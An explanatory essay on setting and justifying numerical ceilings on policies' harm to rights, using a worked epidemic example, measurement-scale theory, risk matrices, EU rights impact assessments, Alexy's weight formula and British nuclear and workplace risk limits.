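# Setting and justifying numerical limits on policies that affect rights

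## What a numerical limit on harm to a right is

A numerical limit on harm to a right is a tool for choosing among public policies. An analyst uses an impact scale from 0 to 1 to score how badly each option would harm a right, such as the right to life, to liberty or to control over information about oneself. The decision-maker rejects every option that scores above a fixed limit, then chooses the most beneficial of the rest. Such a limit is a rights-based constraint, which is a rule that excludes a policy because of what it does to a right, even if the policy has a larger total benefit than the alternatives.

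### Rights as limits and rights as goals

The best-known account of rights as limits on action is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick called these limits "side constraints". They restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of rights. He contrasted this view with treating rights as a goal, which means adding up all the violations in a society, weighted by seriousness, and acting to make the total as small as possible. Nozick called this second view a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall) and changes only what is added up.

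Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, killing people and burning part of a town. The authorities could calm the mob by punishing one person they know to be innocent. If the goal is to minimize rights violations, they should punish that person, since one violation would prevent many. If respecting rights is a side constraint, they may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes the same point with a simpler case, in which A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z.

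Constraints of this kind leave plenty of room for goals. Nozick described a combined view, on which a person should, among the available acts that "don't violate constraints C, act so as to maximize goal G". The numerical version replaces C with a list of ceilings, one for each right. Write V(p) for the benefit of policy p, s_r(p) for its score on right r, and c_r for the ceiling on that right. The decision rule is then:

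choose the policy p with the largest V(p) among those for which s_r(p) ≤ c_r for every right r.

A policy is admissible if it meets the condition for every right. A single breach excludes it, and a very low score on one right cannot make up for a high score on another.

Engineers and operations researchers have used the same procedure for decades and call it the epsilon-constraint method. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces it to work by Haimes and colleagues in 1971 and defines each bound as the maximum acceptable value of the quantity it limits. In most such models, a constraint represents some scarcity, such as a budget. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, use the term "values-driven constraints" for those that modellers add to guarantee a baseline ethical or social standard. A ceiling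 on harm to a right is a values-driven constraint. A city that runs out of money cannot go on spending, but nothing physical stops it from ordering a lockdown that breaks its own ceiling on harm to liberty, so the ceiling binds only as far as somebody has a good reason for it.

### Trigger, ceiling and override level

A cut-off is any value at which the verdict on a policy changes. British workplace noise law has examples of the three kinds of cut-off that matter here.

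The trigger is the lowest score that counts as an impact on the right. Under *The Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005*, an employer's specific duties begin when an employee's average exposure over a day or a week is likely to reach 80 decibels. The employer must then assess the risk, provide ear protection to anyone who asks for it, and give information and training. Below 80 decibels, the employer has only a general duty to keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

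The ceiling is the highest score a policy may have on a right and still be admissible. For noise it is 87 decibels, again averaged over a day or a week. An employer who finds that someone's exposure has exceeded it must reduce the exposure at once, find out why it happened and change the arrangements. Inspectors take ear protectors into account when they compare exposure with the ceiling, but not when they compare it with the 80-decibel trigger, so the gap between the two is effectively wider than seven decibels. Neither number applies to people who choose to be exposed to noise. *Employers' responsibilities*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates British workplaces, excludes members of the public "making an informed choice to go to noisy places". This fits Nozick's view that the wrong lies in using people without their consent.

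The override level is the size of benefit at which a decision-maker may adopt a policy although it breaks a ceiling. Nozick imagined a tool lent on a condition that the borrower may break only if the gain from doing so is above a specified amount. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of AI companies' policies, draws on older rules for people who hold confidences, including a Californian one that lets a psychotherapist disclose what a patient has said to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The word "serious" sets the override level there, without a figure. Under the noise regulations, the Health and Safety Executive may exempt emergency services from the 87-decibel limit, and the defence secretary may grant exemptions for national security, but neither power comes with a figure for how much must be at stake. Both overrides are therefore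 matters of judgment, although the noise regulations set the trigger and the ceiling to the decibel.

Philosophers disagree about whether a constraint on harming people should give way to a large enough benefit. Threshold deontology is the view that it does when only violating it would avert a catastrophe. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of what happens in such cases.

### Four policies for an epidemic

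Suppose a city faces an epidemic and has four policies to choose from. Under A, it only issues advice. Under B, it tests people, and its staff trace contacts by asking infected people whom they met. Under C, it requires residents to carry a phone that records their contacts automatically. Under D, it imposes a lockdown. The numbers in the table are invented, and the benefit column is in arbitrary points.

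| Policy | Life | Liberty | Information | Benefit | Admissible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: advice only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | yes |
| B: testing with manual contact tracing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55 | yes |
| C: compulsory phone tracing | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 70 | no (information) |
| D: lockdown | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 80 | no (life, liberty) |
| *Ceiling* | *0.15* | *0.50* | *0.40* | | |

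The lockdown has the largest benefit, but it exceeds two of the limits. Phone tracing is well within the limits on life and liberty but exceeds the limit on information by 0.05. That leaves A and B, and the city adopts B because its benefit is 55 and A's is 20.

The meaning of a liberty score of 0.30 depends on the outcomes that fix the scale, and the example takes the scores as given. The life score counts only deaths that the policy causes, for instance among patients whose operations the hospitals postpone. Deaths that the policy prevents count as benefits. This is Nozick's distinction in numerical form. If the city subtracted the deaths prevented from the deaths caused, a policy could kill many people and still score 0 on life if it saved more, and the life score would measure progress toward a goal.

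The example is much more lenient in another respect than Nozick, who wrote of individuals as inviolable. A ceiling of 0.15 on life allows some deaths, and B passes with a score of 0.10. A numerical limit therefore has the form of a side constraint, but its strictness isn't fixed, so somebody has to choose the number.

### Why a weight does not do the same job

An alternative to ceilings is to put harm and benefit into the same units and subtract. Suppose the city adds up each policy's three harm scores, multiplies the sum by 50 and subtracts the result from the policy's benefit. A then comes to 14, B to 22.5, C to 27.5 and D to 34. D, the lockdown, wins with 80 points of benefit minus 46 of harm, although it does the most harm in total and breaks two of the three ceilings.

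Some economists think rights should enter a decision as weights. *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism* (Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004) gives people's wellbeing more weight where they have a stronger right to its source. In its example, one of two people earns all the income, and both have a basic right to 4 units of it. With 50 units to divide, an equal split maximises the unweighted sum of wellbeing. Under one set of weights that favours basic needs and earned property, the weighted sum is greatest when the earner keeps 40 and the other person gets 10. Rights change the rate at which one person's wellbeing is traded off against the other's, but all of it can still be traded off.

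Barrett and colleagues object that constraints don't allow a right to be balanced against the benefits lost by respecting it, and that they don't help compare two situations that both violate rights. A defender of constraints will reply that they are meant to prevent such balancing. The second objection is harder to answer. If the city could choose only between C and D, the decision rule would return no answer, while the weighted sum would still rank them.

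In the example, making the weight heavier does not give the protection of a ceiling. As the weight rises from 50, the lockdown stays in front until the weight reaches 75, when A takes the lead, and B never wins. B also cannot win if each right has its own weight. This can be shown with a lottery of 200 tickets, of which 67 select A, 95 select C and 38 select D. Its average benefit is 55.15, and its average scores are about 0.072 on life, 0.297 on liberty and 0.2495 on information. These averages are all slightly better than B's figures, so the lottery's average weighted total is higher than B's whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. At least one of the three policies in the lottery must therefore have a higher total than B.

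This is a known weakness of weighted sums when the options are few and separate. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), on deciding which power stations to run, says bounds have the significant advantage of not requiring the problem to be convex. A problem is convex, roughly, if any two options can be blended and the blend does at least as well as their average.

The contrast is weaker where the options do form a continuous convex range. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a binding limit on harm there has the same effect as an extra weight on that harm. For example, suppose a curfew can last any length of time, and each further minute does a little less good than the one before. A ceiling on lost liberty stops the curfew at some length, and a weight equal to the benefit per unit of lost liberty at that length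 would stop it there too. But the city can work out that weight only once it has the ceiling, and a different ceiling or epidemic would call for a different weight.

Nozick considered giving infinite weight to one's own violations of rights, but set the idea aside as "gimmicky". The example supports his judgment. An infinite weight on the harm scores would select A, since the smallest reduction in harm would then outweigh any loss of benefit. The ceilings select B, because harm below a ceiling does not count against a policy. To match the ceilings, the infinite penalty would have to start at 0.15, 0.50 and 0.40, which would make it the same rule.

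A ceiling makes the exact number matter in a way that a weight does not. At a weight of 50 points per unit, the 0.05 by which phone tracing exceeds the information ceiling lowers its score by 2.5 points. Under the ceiling, the same 0.05 rules phone tracing out, and the city loses 15 points of benefit. Harm affects the decision only when it crosses the ceiling, and an official can choose a ceiling that favours a particular policy. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which concerns the design of physical structures, states the general theorem that any efficient option, meaning one that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, wins under some set of bounds. All four of the city's policies are efficient, so any of them, including the lockdown, comes out best if the three ceilings are set exactly at its own scores. An official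 could therefore get the result they wanted by choosing the ceilings, and the calculation would look just as rigorous.

### Why have a line, and why put it here?

Anyone who defends a ceiling therefore has to explain why the city should have one at all instead of weighing harm against benefit, and why it should be set at, say, 0.40 when 0.39 or 0.41 looks just as good.

A convincing argument for having a limit can leave open where to set it. Suppose a councillor believes that residents have a claim to keep their contacts private, and that no ordinary gain in public health can override it. That is a reason for having some ceiling on information, but it supports a ceiling of 0.40, under which the city adopts B, just as well as one of 0.45, under which the city adopts C and makes everyone carry the phone. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) bars any option that violates rights,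 however good its total score. It also states that its weights and floors "are not technical facts supplied by a formula" and need constitutional, democratic, professional and community-specific justification.

Nozick also faced the question of where to place a limit, in his case on risk. Almost everything people do puts others in slight danger, so a theory of rights has to settle how much danger amounts to a violation. Nozick considered using a single value for all acts, so that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to them (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches that value. The natural candidate was the harm done by the least harmful act that certainly violates a right. But in the tradition Nozick was defending, stealing a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum for harms that are certain to occur, and the value can't be taken from one. Nozick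 found it hard to imagine a principled way for that tradition to set the limit.

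## How harm to a right is put on a scale

To build an impact scale, an analyst decides what to measure, describes the outcomes that fix points on the scale (the anchors), scores each policy and, where a harm has several components, combines their scores into one. Every step requires judgment. Combining scores also requires arithmetic, and two scales that both run from 0 to 1 can differ greatly in which calculations are valid for their scores.

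### Building a scale for liberty

To score how badly its four epidemic policies harm liberty, the city could measure how tightly a policy confines people, how long it confines them, how many people it confines, or whether they can ever get back what they lost. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) cover most of these measures. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) quotes the relevant principle, under which companies judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, scope means how many people it affects, and irremediable character means the extent to which those people cannot be restored to their earlier position.

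The number of people a policy harms and the severity of the harm to each person don't always rise together. A month of night curfew affects everybody in the city, but most people recover from it quickly. Mistakenly detaining one person for ten years affects very few people, but that person can't get the years back. An analyst who mainly counts the people affected will score the curfew as worse, while one who looks at the worst-off person will score the detention as worse.

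The next step is to write anchors, which define the levels on the scale. Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* advises New Zealand's public bodies to write definitions for labels such as high, medium and low. Without them, raters can't assign a level accurately, and readers can't tell why a risk received its level. Scores such as 0.25 and 0.50 need written definitions for the same reasons. The following example anchors for the city's liberty scale are fictional, as are the scores.

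| Liberty score | Described outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Residents go where they like, and nobody has to isolate |
| 0.25 | People who test positive must stay at home for ten days |
| 0.50 | Everyone must stay at home at night for a month |
| 0.75 | Everyone must stay at home for three months, except for essential errands |
| 1 | Nobody may leave home for any reason, with no end date |

The analyst places each policy between the anchors it most resembles. B, testing with manual contact tracing, requires the contacts of infected people to isolate too. This is a little worse than the outcome at 0.25, so B gets 0.30. C adds a duty to carry a phone everywhere, so it gets 0.35. D, the lockdown, would last a few weeks, which is worse than a month of curfew but milder than three months at home, so it gets 0.60. A, advice alone, forbids nothing, but it gets 0.05 because employers and neighbours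 may press people to follow it.

With these anchors, the ceiling of 0.50 on liberty means that the city may not restrict its residents' liberty more than a month of night curfew would. Anyone who prefers a ceiling of 0.49 has to describe an outcome slightly milder than that curfew and explain why the limit should be set there. If nobody can describe the difference, the scale is too coarse for 0.49 and 0.50 to mean different things.

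A single set of anchors won't always be enough. The city might instead score a restriction's tightness, its duration and the number of people it affects separately, then combine the results into one liberty score. It could take the average, the highest of the three or their product. The type of scale used for the scores determines which of these methods are valid.

### Order, differences and ratios

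In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the places in a race, only the order counts. The runner in second place may have beaten the third by a second or by a minute, and relabelling the places 1, 5 and 70 would lose nothing. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68, and 68 to 86). But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, and ratios carry information too. Sixty days of confinement is twice as long as 30, whether one counts in days or in hours.

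An ordinal scale allows us to replace every score x with f(x), where f is any increasing function. An interval scale allows only ax + b, and a ratio scale only ax, with a positive in both cases. A conclusion drawn from the scores is safe if it still holds after every replacement the scale allows.

Ceilings do well on this test. For every increasing function f, a score s is at or below a ceiling c exactly when f(s) ≤ f(c), so applying f to a right's ceiling and all its scores leaves the same policies admissible. For example, decibels are logarithmic, and 87 decibels carries about five times the sound energy of 80. If the British government rewrote its 87-decibel ceiling on workplace noise in units of energy, inspectors would find the same workplaces in breach. Averages are less robust. The midpoint of 80 and 87 decibels is 83.5, but the average of the two energies corresponds to about 84.8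 decibels.

Suppose the analyst in the city's case trusts the order of the liberty scores but not the gaps between them. A score of 0.52 for the lockdown would then be as valid as 0.60, because it is still above the other three policies' scores and above the ceiling, so no verdict would change. But the lockdown's total across the three rights would fall from 0.92 to 0.84, and phone tracing, with 0.85, would become the most harmful of the four policies. A ranking by totals or averages therefore needs at least an interval scale. The city scores no restrictions at 0, home isolation for the infected at 0.25, and a month of curfew for everyone at 0.50. For these scores to form an interval scale, the city would have to judge that harm increases as much from the first to the second as from the second to the third.

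In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) use numbers only to rank ethical rules. They propose to build these rules into the development of AI systems in a form that a program can check. Protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, their program finds the highest priority at which the actions break different numbers of rules, and selects the action that breaks fewer there. In one of their examples, an assistant can either keep a confidence, which would lead to serious harm, or disclose private information and prevent the harm. The program selects disclosure because 90 is above 40. It would do the same if the priorities were 2 and 1, and Drechsler and Plump warn that a priority of 100 is not "twice as valuable" as one of 50.

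The warning against adding priority numbers matters because the totals depend on the labels chosen, even when the order of priorities stays the same. Suppose life has priority 100, serious harm 90 and privacy 40, and a lower total is better. An action that endangers life then scores 100, which looks better than the 130 for an action that causes serious harm and also breaches privacy. If the priorities are relabeled 3, 2 and 1, the two actions tie. If life is instead given 1,000, the second action looks better. The program ranks the second action as better under all three sets of labels. However, it also treats one breach at priority 90 as worse than any number of breaches at 40, so a single serious harm counts for more than the exposure of a million people's medical records.

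Comparing harm to different rights requires still more information. Phone tracing scores 0.45 on information and 0.35 on liberty, but this doesn't show that it harms information more, because each scale has its own top anchor. Somebody would have to judge how the worst outcome for information compares with the worst outcome for liberty. Suppose the city replaced the top anchor for information with an outcome half as bad. All the information scores would double, and so would the ceiling, from 0.40 to 0.80, so the same policies would pass. But the totals would now be 0.17 for A, 0.90 for B, 1.30 for C and 1.02 for D, and phone tracing would replace the lockdown as the policy with the highest total harm.

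Ceilings therefore have an advantage over weights that is unrelated to the strictness of rights. A weighted sum needs equal steps on every scale and a rate of exchange between the scales. With ceilings, the city only has to rank the outcomes for each right from best to worst and decide where in that ranking to set the ceiling.

### Ends that move with the options

Analysts often skip the anchors and let the options themselves fix the ends of the scale. This is min-max scaling, which Zarebski and colleagues, for example, use in a study of epidemic policy. The best option on some measure gets 0, the worst gets 1, and any option with the value x in between gets

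(x − min) / (max − min).

The method is convenient when measures come in different units, such as days, deaths and money. It is a poor basis for a ceiling.

Suppose the city is choosing between 5, 30 and 60 days of confinement and has a ceiling of 0.40. The 30-day option scores (30 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 0.45, so the city rejects it. Then someone adds a fourth option of 180 days. The 30-day option now scores (30 − 5) / (180 − 5), or 0.14, and passes, although residents would spend just as long at home. The 60-day option, which had the worst possible score of 1, drops to 0.31 and passes too.

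Converting the ceiling back into days shows the fault. A score of 0.40 equals 27 days with the first three options, but 75 days once the fourth is added. The city has nearly tripled the confinement it allows, though nobody proposed doing so. An official who wants the 30-day policy could bring its score just under 0.40 by adding a 68-day option, which is far less extreme than 180 days. Removing an option can have the opposite effect. If the city withdraws the 60-day plan from the original list, the 30-day plan becomes the longest and scores 1.

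At the other end of the scale, the 5-day option scores 0 because it is the shortest. If every option were terrible, the least terrible would still score 0 and meet any ceiling, so the ceiling would not be a side constraint, which must be able to rule out every option.

Fixed anchors avoid these problems. If 0 stands for no confinement and 1 for 100 days, the three options score 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60 whatever else is on the list, and a ceiling of 0.40 always means 40 days. A 180-day option would lie beyond the top of the scale, but the analyst can score it 1 if the score is used only to check whether the option exceeds 0.40. Capping the score would distort an average, because 100 days and 180 days would count the same.

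Someone still has to choose the fixed anchors, and that choice can affect whether an option passes. If the city had set 1 at 200 days, the 60-day option would score 0.30 and pass a ceiling of 0.40. Whoever sets the ceiling therefore has to know the anchors, and anyone who later changes the anchors has to convert the ceiling too.

### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many organisations combine sub-scores in a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Under EEA Grants' *FO Manual Annex A*, managers of publicly funded programmes in Europe rate likelihood and consequence from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Software multiplies the two ratings, so a risk rated medium (2) on both gets a score of 4.

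*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. It also shows that where likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare, the ratings can be worse than choosing at random.

It is easy to construct an example in which the matrix ranks two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that likelihood is low under 10 percent, medium from 10 to 50 percent and high above that, and that severity is low for fewer than 10 wrongful detentions, medium for 10 to 100 and high for more than 100. A 12 percent chance of 12 wrongful detentions is medium on both scales and scores 2 × 2 = 4. A 9 percent chance of 1,000 wrongful detentions has low likelihood and high severity, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The matrix ranks the first risk as worse, but its expected harm is 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 detentions, while the second's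 is 0.09 × 1,000 = 90, more than 60 times as much.

Part of the problem comes from multiplying ordinal numbers, which show only the order of the levels. If the manual had labelled its top level 5 instead of 3, the second risk would score 5 and come out ahead, though the levels themselves would be the same. Moving the starting point can also change the ranking, because multiplication needs a zero that means "none", and the lowest level means only "low". On a matrix with five levels numbered from 1 to 5, a risk with the lowest likelihood and the highest severity scores 5, and one at the second level on both scores 4. If the same levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the scores become 0 and 1, and the second risk ranks higher.

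Replacing the products with words or colours fixes only that part of the problem. Each level also covers a wide range, which is enough on its own to cause errors here. If the matrix treats low likelihood with high severity as worse than medium with medium, it puts the two risks above in the right order. But a 0.1 percent chance of 101 detentions is also low with high, and a 40 percent chance of 90 detentions is also medium with medium. The expected harms are about 0.1 and 36 detentions, so that ranking gets this pair wrong, and the opposite ranking would get the first pair wrong.

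Where the data exist, assessors can multiply the actual probability of harm by the number of people affected, rather than scores for them, because both are on ratio scales. Expected harm then has a definite meaning, although it treats a small chance of a catastrophe the same as a near-certain minor harm when the products are equal. For many rights the data don't exist. Nobody has measured lost privacy in units, for example, and the methods that European bodies now recommend for rights are mostly ordinal because such data are missing.

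### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they put a high-risk AI system to use. These organisations include public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed AI providers, users and experts, and reported that many people in the field don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

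The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the official questionnaire is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA, and its questions follow the list in Article 27. Once the template is final, organisations will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission is also looking for organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems.

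Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has the most developed method for turning such an assessment into ratings. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) distinguishes ordinal variables, which only rank things, from cardinal ones, whose differences or ratios are meaningful, and treats risks to rights as ordinal. Assessors use four levels without numerical values and read the overall level for each right off a four-by-four grid. Each right keeps its own result, so a low risk to one cannot compensate for a high risk to another. Mantelero criticises two methods that use numerical scores, the Canadian government's and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA. The Canadian method adds up points across a long questionnaire and sorts the total into four levels, so answers about different matters can offset each other.

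The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has turned this approach into software, which it published on 7 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Users describe the system, select the rights it affects and give four ratings for each right. They then enter the measures they will take to reduce the risk, and the tool recalculates the remaining risk. DPD en xarxa, a community of data protection officers, developed the underlying model, which dates from January 2025. Its *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the ratings in a series of small tables. Probability (how likely the harm is) and exposure (how many people it could reach) give a level of likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it give a level of severity. Likelihood and severity then give the overall level for the right. Gravity, exposure and effort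 to reverse correspond to scale, scope and irremediable character.

At the European level, Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises researchers who apply for EU funding. The note, from the Commission's research department, is dated May 2026 and "does not constitute official EU guidance". According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, applicants rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. APDCAT's *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA* confirms that Mantelero also led the group behind the Catalan model, so the similarity between the two methods is weak evidence that different institutions would arrive at the same approach independently.

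Ceilings work well when each right is scored separately, but less well when the scores are sorted into the four levels. Suppose the city's analyst rates scores below 0.25 as low, scores from 0.25 up to 0.50 as medium and scores from 0.50 up to 0.75 as high. Manual tracing and phone tracing then both rate low on life, medium on liberty and medium on information, so no set of ceilings stated in levels can admit one and exclude the other. Because phone tracing has the larger benefit, the city would never choose manual tracing. It could restore its original choice only by moving the boundary between medium and high on information to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.45. Coarse levels spare an assessor from defending a score of 0.40 against 0.41, but the city would still have to justify where it put the boundary, just as it had to justify the ceiling.

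The Catalan tool also leaves the final decision open. The authority states that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization", and the organisation remains responsible for analysing them. A rating of "high" is a reason to reduce the risk, but a ceiling would express a separate judgment about how much remaining risk is too much.

### What goes into a rating

Malgieri and Santos object that many assessment methods define severity with synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". These words don't help an assessor judge how severe a harm is. They propose a list of more concrete parameters and have assessors rate each one low, medium or high.

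Some parameters concern the breach of a legal rule: how serious the law considers it, whether it is reversible, how long it lasts, how widely it extends and how many rules it breaks. Others concern how serious the breach seems to society as a whole, to the groups it affects and to individuals. The rest concern its effects on people's lives, including money, time, health, lost opportunities and the number of people affected.

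This is a better guide to anchors than a list of synonyms, because an assessor can find out how long a restriction lasts or how many people it covers. Several of the parameters can still mislead, as Malgieri and Santos acknowledge. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets maximum fines of €10 million for some breaches and €20 million for others, or a share of turnover if that is higher. The higher maximum is evidence that legislators consider those breaches worse, but not that they are twice as bad, since a fine also reflects blame and the need to deter. People's perceptions can also mislead, because they may feel safe when a platform promises to anonymise their data, even if the anonymisation is faulty and outsiders can identify them.

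A count of broken rules can also include the same failure several times. A company that obtains consent without telling people they can withdraw it breaks at least four provisions of the GDPR, all of which rest on the same idea. The parameters overlap in a similar way, because duration and reversibility each appear as features of both the breach and its effects. If an assessor converted the ratings to 1, 2 and 3 and added them up, a long-lasting, irreversible harm would score twice for its duration and twice for its irreversibility.

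Malgieri and Santos describe their parameters as "cumulative and additive", yet they say severity is not a straightforward calculation and tell assessors to look at the interference as a whole. Looking at the whole is safer, because ratings of low, medium and high are ordinal and their sum would depend on the numbers assigned to them. But an overall judgment is hard to check. Two careful assessors could go through the same list of parameters and reach different levels of severity, although the list makes it easier to find where they disagree.

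### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has done the most to put numbers on the way courts balance rights. In Alexy's account, a court facing a conflict between two principles, such as freedom of expression and the protection of a person's dignity, compares them by the quotient

W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × R(i)) / (I(j) × W(j) × R(j)).

I(i) is how seriously a measure interferes with principle i, and I(j) is how serious it would be for principle j if the state did not take the measure. W(i) and W(j) are the importance of the principles in the abstract, and R(i) and R(j) are the reliability of the evidence on each side. Alexy scores both interference and abstract importance as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is not evidently false. The three values for i are multiplied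 together and divided by the product of the three for j. Principle i prevails if the quotient is above 1, principle j prevails if it is below 1, and they tie if it is exactly 1. The values for interference and importance double at each step because, in Alexy's view, a right becomes increasingly hard to override as the interference becomes more serious.

Alexy's best-known illustration is a 1992 case of the German Federal Constitutional Court. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The two principles have equal abstract importance and the facts are certain, so only the seriousness of each interference affects the result. The constitutional court regarded the damages as a serious interference with freedom of expression, which gives a 4. On Alexy's reading,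 it regarded "born murderer", in its satirical context, as at most a moderate interference with the officer's rights, which gives a 2. The quotient is 4/2 = 2, so the magazine wins on that point. "Cripple" was a serious interference, so the quotient is 4/4 = 1, and the award for that insult could stand.

Critics often object that the numbers add nothing to the judgments behind them, and in the *Titanic* case they are right. Once the judges have decided that the damages were serious and the insult moderate, they already know which side prevails. Any three increasing numbers would give the same answer, because a quotient is above 1 exactly when its numerator is larger than its denominator. Alexy replies that the numbers stand for statements such as "the interference is serious", which need ordinary legal argument, and that the formula shows how those statements fit together. This is a sensible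 defence of the formula as a way to lay out an argument, but in making it Alexy concedes that the arithmetic isn't a source of evidence.

The objection understates the problem when the evidence differs in quality, because the choice of numbers then affects the outcome. Suppose one side has a serious interference supported by evidence that is only plausible, and the other has a moderate interference supported by certain evidence. With Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4 for light, moderate and serious interferences, the comparison is 4 × 1/2 against 2 × 1, a tie. With 1, 3 and 9, it is 4.5 against 3, and the serious interference prevails. With 1, 2 and 3, it is 1.5 against 2, and the moderate interference prevails. All three sets of values rest on the same judgments about what is light, moderate and serious. Alexy's claim about increasing resistance is a reason to reject 1, 2 and 3, whose steps are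 equal, but not a reason to prefer 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 9. The formula multiplies, so it needs ratio scales, but the judges have supplied only an order.

### Violations and interferences

Some lawyers would reject all of these scales because they think a right is either violated or not, so a court should ask whether somebody broke the rule, not how much harm resulted. Malgieri and Santos cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for a version of this position, in which a violation doesn't require any harm. They agree that a right is either violated or not, but reply that *interferences* with a right come in degrees, and that a violation is an interference so serious that a court won't tolerate it.

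They illustrate the range with privacy. Staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is more serious, filming them in their living room through an open window is more serious still, and filming them in the toilet is among the worst. Similarly, in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about laws that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court must assess such laws by "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

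The camera example strongly supports an ordinal scale. Almost everyone would put the four cases in the same order, but few people would claim to know whether the step from the crowd to the living room is larger than the step from the living room to the toilet. The scale measures degrees of interference, and a ceiling turns that measurement into a yes-or-no answer. Someone who holds that rights are either violated or not can therefore accept the scale, provided there is a good reason for where the ceiling is set.

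The same range needs a threshold at its lower end, since Malgieri and Santos count even the most trivial "social contacts" as interferences. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that compensation for non-material damage under the GDPR requires no minimum level of seriousness, and that even fear that somebody will misuse one's data can qualify as such damage.

A harder problem for the reply is that the seriousness of an interference doesn't settle whether it violates a right. Stealing a penny, in Nozick's example, does tiny harm but still violates a right. Isolating a person with a deadly infection is a much larger interference, which many people would consider justified. How much interference the Court of Justice accepts depends on its purpose. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify laws requiring companies to retain traffic and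 location data, so the same interference would be unlawful if it were meant to catch petty offenders.

A single ceiling can't reproduce that. The city's limit on information rules out phone tracing whether an epidemic is mild or devastating. The city could set different ceilings for different purposes, which would be closer to what the courts do, but it would then have to justify several numbers. Or it could keep one ceiling and add an override level for emergencies.

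## How limits on harm to life are set

Regulators can count deaths, so they can write a limit on harm to life as a probability of dying instead of grading the harm as medium or high. British safety regulators have also published their reasons for the figures they use, so readers can check how well each reason supports the figure.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from some activity, usually over a year. Regulators normally calculate it for a hypothetical person, such as someone living at the boundary of a nuclear site. Societal risk is how often the activity causes an accident that kills at least N people. The two can differ widely. A remote explosives store might give its two guards a high chance of death, but it could never kill a hundred people. A chemical works beside a city could kill thousands in one accident even if each resident's chance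 of death is tiny.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) uses two lines. HSE treats a risk above the upper line as unacceptable, so that line is a ceiling. Between the lines, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Below the lower line, HSE normally asks for nothing more. The lower line is therefore a kind of trigger, but only for the regulator's attention, because the operator's legal duty to take reasonable precautions applies at every level of risk.

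The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate body since 2014, builds on the same scheme. Its current draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), adds a limit on large accidents.

| What the limit covers | Ceiling (chance per year) | Lower line (chance per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of a worker, any industry (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
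| Death of any one person from nuclear accidents (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

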